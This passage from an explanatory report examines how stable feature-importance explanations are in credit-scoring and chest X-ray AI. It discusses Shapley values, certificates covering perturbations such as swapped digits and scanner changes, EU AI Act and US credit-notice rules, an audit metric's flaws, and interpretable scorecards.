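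The theorem of Lin and colleagues also suggests a better rule for ties. The gap between two Shapley values is a weighted average of differences between partial predictions, so if no partial prediction changes by more than ε, the gap cannot change by more than 2ε. A bank could rank two features only when their scores differ by more than 2ε, and call them tied otherwise. If its old and new models never differ by more than 0.01 on realistic applications, a feature that leads another by more than 0.02 will still rank higher after the update.

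Unlike DASH, this rule keeps the deployed model's own scores and needs no extra models to rank the features. But it requires exact conditional removal and a proven value of ε, which can't be established just by comparing the models on past applicants. For models like 2x₁ and 2x₂, the rule may also leave most correlated features tied.

### Should an explanation be more stable than the model?

One view is that an explanation should change whenever the model's behaviour does. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP scores add up to the model's output, so they can be stable only if the output is. Suppose a credit model is a decision tree with three features, and its output jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when income reaches $50,000. The three scores must then change by a total of 0.6, so at least one changes by 0.2 or more.

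A smoother explanation doesn't help the applicant who earns $49,900 and most needs to know about the jump. If the bank thinks $100 shouldn't matter so much, it should change the model.

This argument applies only where the output jumps, but many explanations are unstable where the output hardly changes. In the earlier example of a couple scored by the higher of their two incomes, a $200 correction switched the gradient from one partner to the other, while the Shapley values barely moved. Both were correct, because the gradient described the slope and the Shapley values described the effect of removing each income. Whether stability conflicts with faithfulness here depends on which aspect of the model the explanation is supposed to describe.

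Others use a model to learn about the world, and for them an explanation that changes with the random seed is a problem even if it describes each model perfectly. A medical researcher, for example, may want to know which measurements of a cell are associated with cancer. Caraker and colleagues list four pairs of features from the breast cancer data that published studies had ranked as if their order were stable. Across the 50 models, the features in these pairs swapped order at rates of 28% to 48%. Each published ranking may have been faithful to one model, but another researcher who repeated the study could easily have found the reverse order. An average with ties is more useful to the medical researcher, who isn't interested in any one model.

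Even when models agree, their explanations can be misleading about the world. If every scan of a tumour in the training data came from the same hospital, all 50 models might rely on that hospital's scanner, and the average would be stable but misleading. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* gives another reason for caution, because one of the methods that scored highest on its stability index was mutual information, which measures how strongly a feature and the output are associated across a dataset. The paper treats mutual information as a baseline and not as an explanation because it doesn't describe individual predictions, which is probably also a large part of why it is so stable.

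An explanation can also become less faithful without changing. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a simplified explanation can match a model well on the training data and fail after a modest shift in the population. Suppose an explanation describes a credit model correctly except for self-employed applicants, who make up 2% of applicants. If their share rises to 20%, the explanation is wrong ten times as often, although neither it nor the model has changed. The paper recommends using several explanation methods instead of one, but in this example that helps only if some of them describe the model correctly for self-employed applicants.

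The case for following the model seems stronger for a refused applicant, because one particular model refused her. She also benefits from knowing how far the explanation holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* considers SHAP scores reported with a region around the input and a limit on how far each score can move within it. The sum of these limits is a limit on how far the output can move, which can't be worked out from the scores alone. With limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, the output stays within 0.05 of its current value throughout the region. For the applicant who earns $49,900, another $100 of income would raise her score from 0.2 to 0.8, so the region would have to end before $50,000, and the bank could tell her about the increase.

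## What certificates offer in credit, medicine and law

People refused a loan in the United States or the European Union have a legal right to an explanation. The main rules require the explanation to be accurate, specific or clear, but they don't require it to be stable. A lender that changes its main reason after a trivial correction to an application can still comply if both reasons were accurate.

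### European rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do.

The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the transparency rules as amended in July 2026. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, such as banks and hospitals, to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate and robust the system is and, "where applicable", what it can provide to help explain its output. The Commission's *Article 15* page says systems must be accurate, robust, consistent in their performance, and resilient to errors and manipulated inputs, but it doesn't mention explanations.

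Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable feature rankings are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that providers must disclose under Article 13. They cite the clause on circumstances affecting accuracy and robustness, but the wording they rely on, about risks to health, safety and rights, is in the next clause. Their argument seems plausible under that next clause if a misleading ranking could harm someone. Even then, the provider would have to disclose the instability but would not have to limit it.

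Neither article applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page, they will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028. The amending law, reproduced on the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, also allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to some products where other EU law protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products. Software that reads chest X-rays may therefore be regulated mainly under medical device law.

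Article 86 gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers only Annex III systems, so a borrower who is refused a loan can use it, but a patient whose X-ray is read by an AI system generally can't. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect before then.

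Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right, as data protection law often does. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an Austrian woman who was refused a ten-euro-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation of a past decision, so it doesn't have to stay valid after the model is retrained.

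### American credit notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, either at once or on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

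The interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender may lawfully compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. People who just passed average 35 and 50, so she falls short by 15 and 20, and credit history is the main reason. All applicants average 50 and 55, so by that comparison she falls short by 30 and 25, and income is the main reason.

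Once the lender has chosen a method, though, stability is easy to prove for a simple scorecard. Under the first method, credit history leads by 5 points, so any correction that changes one factor's score by less than 5 points leaves credit history first.

The regulation still requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, including one on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In April 2026 the agency amended other parts of the regulation. The summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page describes changes to discrimination rules but none to the notices. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports a lawsuit seeking to overturn them.

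The order of the reasons matters more under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose the score's key factors in order of importance. If two correlated factors swap places after retraining, the disclosure changes.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Someone who corrects a mistake and is refused again could compare the two explanations, which gives applicants more chances to notice unstable reasons.

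### Guidance on medical AI

In 2024, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles. The principles advise manufacturers to communicate a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and its logic when available, but they set no limit on how much an explanation may change between similar scans.

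The US Food and Drug Administration lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates, such as retraining a model, and how the manufacturer will test them. The agency can then approve the updates in advance. A manufacturer could include explanation stability among the tests, but the agency's 2024 guidance on these plans is mainly about keeping the device safe and effective.

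General technical guidance has a similar gap. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the American standards agency NIST, does not include stability among its principles. It recommends that systems give explanations, that people can understand them, that the explanations correctly reflect how the system works, and that the system operates only within its limits.

### Which changes a certificate could cover

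A certificate would therefore be voluntary for now, and its value depends on whether it covers the changes that happen in practice.

| Change | Credit refusal | Chest X-ray reading |
|---|---|---|
| Small measurement error | Rent is wrong by a few dollars: yes | Slight sensor noise: yes, within a small radius |
| Structured error | Two digits of income are swapped: yes, by trying every swap | The patient stands slightly to one side: yes, by trying every shift |
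| New source of data | Another credit bureau supplies the records: only if the bank can bound the differences | The hospital buys a new scanner: only if a formula describes the difference |
| Retraining | Small updates: sometimes. Full retraining: rarely in advance | The same |
| Gaming by an outsider | An applicant invents income to win approval: no, because the decision changes | Someone edits the image to move the heatmap: only if the edit is tiny |
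| Gaming by the provider | The bank picks a convenient explanation method: no, unless the method is fixed beforehand | The manufacturer does the same: no, unless the method is fixed beforehand |

Swapped digits show why the shape of the perturbation set matters. Someone who types $54,000 with two neighbouring digits reversed enters $45,000 or $50,400. A box wide enough to include both would also include thousands of incomes that this mistake could not produce. The bank can instead try every swap. With 20 fields of five digits each, there are at most 80 single swaps and 3,040 pairs of swaps in different fields. If the explanation method is deterministic, running it on all 3,120 altered applications proves whether any of these errors would change that applicant's main reason, even if the model is a decision tree. If a swap does change it, the bank learns which entries to double-check.

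The same approach works for changes in a patient's position. If the image can move by up to five pixels in each direction, there are 121 positions to try, and the auditor has to move each heatmap back before comparing it. Allowing each pixel's brightness to change slightly wouldn't cover these shifts, because moving the edge of a rib by one pixel can turn a dark pixel bright.

Certifying that an explanation stays stable under a new scanner is harder. Suppose the scanner changes the contrast by raising each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power between 0.8 and 1.25. A mid-grey pixel, at 0.5, could then fall anywhere between 0.42 and 0.57, a change of up to 0.08. The chest X-ray certificates of Wicker and colleagues covered changes of at most 0.025. A verifier that varied only the exponent would have a much smaller set of images to check than one that let every pixel vary separately.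 If the scanner also sharpens edges by a method its manufacturer keeps secret, nobody can write down the set of images to certify.

Most certificates issued before a model is fully retrained do not cover the retrained model, as the eight-change benchmark showed for counterfactual advice. After retraining, the bank can run both the old and new models on the applications it has already explained. This can show exactly whose reasons changed, but the check comes too late for the bank to promise any applicant a stable explanation.

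Proofs also cost money. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification for safety- or security-critical uses and cheaper diagnostic methods elsewhere. Certification may still suit credit models that have few features and whose likely errors are easy to list.

### An audit that offers "trust certification"

Ralinirina and colleagues offer their cheaper audit as "trust certification". It gives each explanation a Trust Score, which is the average of a robustness score R and a fidelity score F:

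R = 1 − average of D( E(x), E(x + δ) ) over random draws of δ

F = 1 − average of |f(x) − f(x with its top k features masked)| / |f(x)| over several values of k

T = (R + F) / 2

E(x) is the list of importance scores, scaled to add up to 1, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. Masking replaces a feature's value with its average.

Their malnutrition models use 83 features. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 30 cases, ten times per case. Trust Scores ranged from 0.640, for an XGBoost model explained with LIME, to 0.871, for a regularised random forest (one restricted to make it simpler) explained with SHAP.

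The robustness half is a measurement because it averages over random noise. One random forest explained with SHAP had a robustness of 0.902. If D can range from 0 to 1, the 300 comparisons behind that average could include 29 in which the explanation changed completely. The ranges reported around the Trust Scores don't rule this out, since they describe uncertainty about the average.

Random noise is also a poor way to find the worst edit when there are many features. With 83 features, the noise typically has a length of about 0.9 but moves the input only about 0.1 in any particular direction. Someone who knows which direction changes the explanation most can move the input about nine times as far in that direction with an edit of the same length. More random draws would estimate the average more precisely but would almost never include such an edit.

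The fidelity half has a more basic problem, because F is higher when masking the top features changes the prediction less. If a prediction of 0.8 stays the same, F is 1, even though those features evidently didn't matter. If it falls to 0.2, F is only 0.25. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a high F as evidence that the features matter, but their fidelity of 0.984 for a neural network means that masking the top three features LIME chose changed the prediction by less than 2% on average.

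This also affects the finding that regularisation raised the Trust Score for all six pairs of model and method. Fidelity rose in every pair, so masking features had less effect on the regularised models. For XGBoost with SHAP, robustness fell, and the whole gain in Trust Score came from fidelity.

Replacing F with 1 − F would correct the direction. But the original XGBoost model with SHAP would then have the highest Trust Score, about 0.68, even though its explanations sometimes gave every feature a score of zero. Combining the two halves in one number hides this failure, so an auditor should report them separately.

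### When the bank and the applicant want different things

A bank may prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge, while a loan applicant wants one that reveals mistakes. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations computed after the fact cannot serve both. A complex model has no single correct post-hoc explanation. Different methods give different explanations, and each method's result depends on settings such as the reference input or the sample of other applicants. The bank controls these choices, so it can pick an explanation that suits it, and the applicant usually can't show that the explanation is wrong. A regulator with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly.

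A certificate limits the bank in two ways. It must specify the explanation method and its settings, so the bank can't switch methods for an inconvenient applicant or rerun SHAP until it gets the result it wants. A single counterexample can also refute it. If two applicants differ only by an allowed error but receive different main reasons, at least one of their certificates is false.

With four methods, three reference inputs and five random seeds, the bank still has 60 ways to compute an explanation, and a stability certificate rules out only the unstable ones. The bank could choose the most flattering of the rest before the first application arrives, or train a model whose certified explanations look harmless. The reply to Bordt and colleagues therefore works best when a regulator chooses the method, or at least requires the bank to register it in advance. Even then, a certificate can't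 show that the method describes what the applicant needs to know.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues for using models that are interpretable themselves, which would remove the need to choose an explanation method. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, particularly for tabular data with meaningful features. In a 2018 competition on the HELOC credit data, her team entered an interpretable model that was about as accurate as black-box ones.

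Simple models also make mistakes in the data easier to catch. Rudin describes a prisoner who was denied parole after an error in the inputs to a complicated risk score. With a short scorecard, he could have checked the score by adding up the points himself.

Using a scorecard as the model largely solves the problem of unstable explanations when inputs change. The scorecard is also the explanation, so the two cannot differ. An applicant's points can still jump when a correction moves her income into another band, but the explanation then reflects a real change in her score.

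Interpretable models also have the problem of near-equivalent models. Suppose two scorecards are equally accurate, but one uses income and the other uses the ratio of debt to income. A bank that retrains may switch from the first to the second, and the applicant will then receive a different but equally true reason. Simplicity can make this worse. In Caraker and colleagues' analysis, the lasso, a standard way to fit linear models with few features, assigns all the importance to one of two correlated features, so a switch between them replaces the reason entirely.

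Rudin's own argument partly depends on there being many models that perform about equally well, since a larger set is more likely to contain a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin and colleagues, 2024) describes how having many such models makes it possible to choose one with other desirable properties. Stability could be one of them. When the bank retrains its model, it could look for the accurate scorecard closest to the old one instead of accepting whichever one the software returns.

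If the models are small enough, a bank might be able to check all the good ones. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found ways to list every nearly optimal small tree for some datasets. If every tree on the list yields the same main reason for an applicant's decision, that reason is certified for the whole set. The proof would cover only the choice among current models, because new data would change the list.

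Chest X-rays are a harder case because individual pixels have no fixed meaning. Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, but a neural network still computes the similarity, and small edits to the image might change which example it chooses. She also describes a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. A heatmap that always highlighted that word could be stable and faithful, and it would be useful because it exposed a bad model. Certifying the heatmap would not show that the model's diagnosis was sound.

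### What a usable certificate must state

A bank's certificate might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Credit model 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Explanation method | Exact Shapley values, with removed features set to listed averages |
| Perturbation set | One or two swaps of neighbouring digits that leave the refusal unchanged |
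| Distance and threshold | The top feature must stay the same |
| Share certified | 84% of 5,000 refused applicants |
| Abstentions | 5%, because the computation ran out of time |
| Proven unstable | 11%, with the swap that changes the top feature |
| Lapses | When the model, the averages or the application form changes, and after 12 months at the latest |

The bank should report the last two percentages on separate lines because only a counterexample proves instability. It should also give the shares for refused applicants, as here, because they receive the reasons. A high overall figure could come mostly from easy approvals.

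If the method relies on random sampling, the certificate must state the chance of error and whether that chance applies to each case separately or to all cases together.

An applicant also cannot tell from the 84% whether her own case is certified. Her notice should include this in ordinary words, such as "correcting one or two swapped digits would not change this main reason unless it also changed our decision".

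For X-ray software, the certificate should list the scanners it covers and give the radius in brightness steps, so that a radiologist can see how small the radius is. The certificate should lapse when the scanner's processing software changes, even if the AI model doesn't. These terms would fit naturally in the instructions that Article 13 requires, which must already cover maintenance and planned changes to the system.

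When a bank replaces its credit model, a proof about the reasons for a past refusal remains true, provided the bank keeps a copy, because those reasons describe the old model. Advice about how to qualify next time depends on the new model. The bank could back that advice with a written promise to approve anyone who follows it within six months, which is simpler than a proof about future models.
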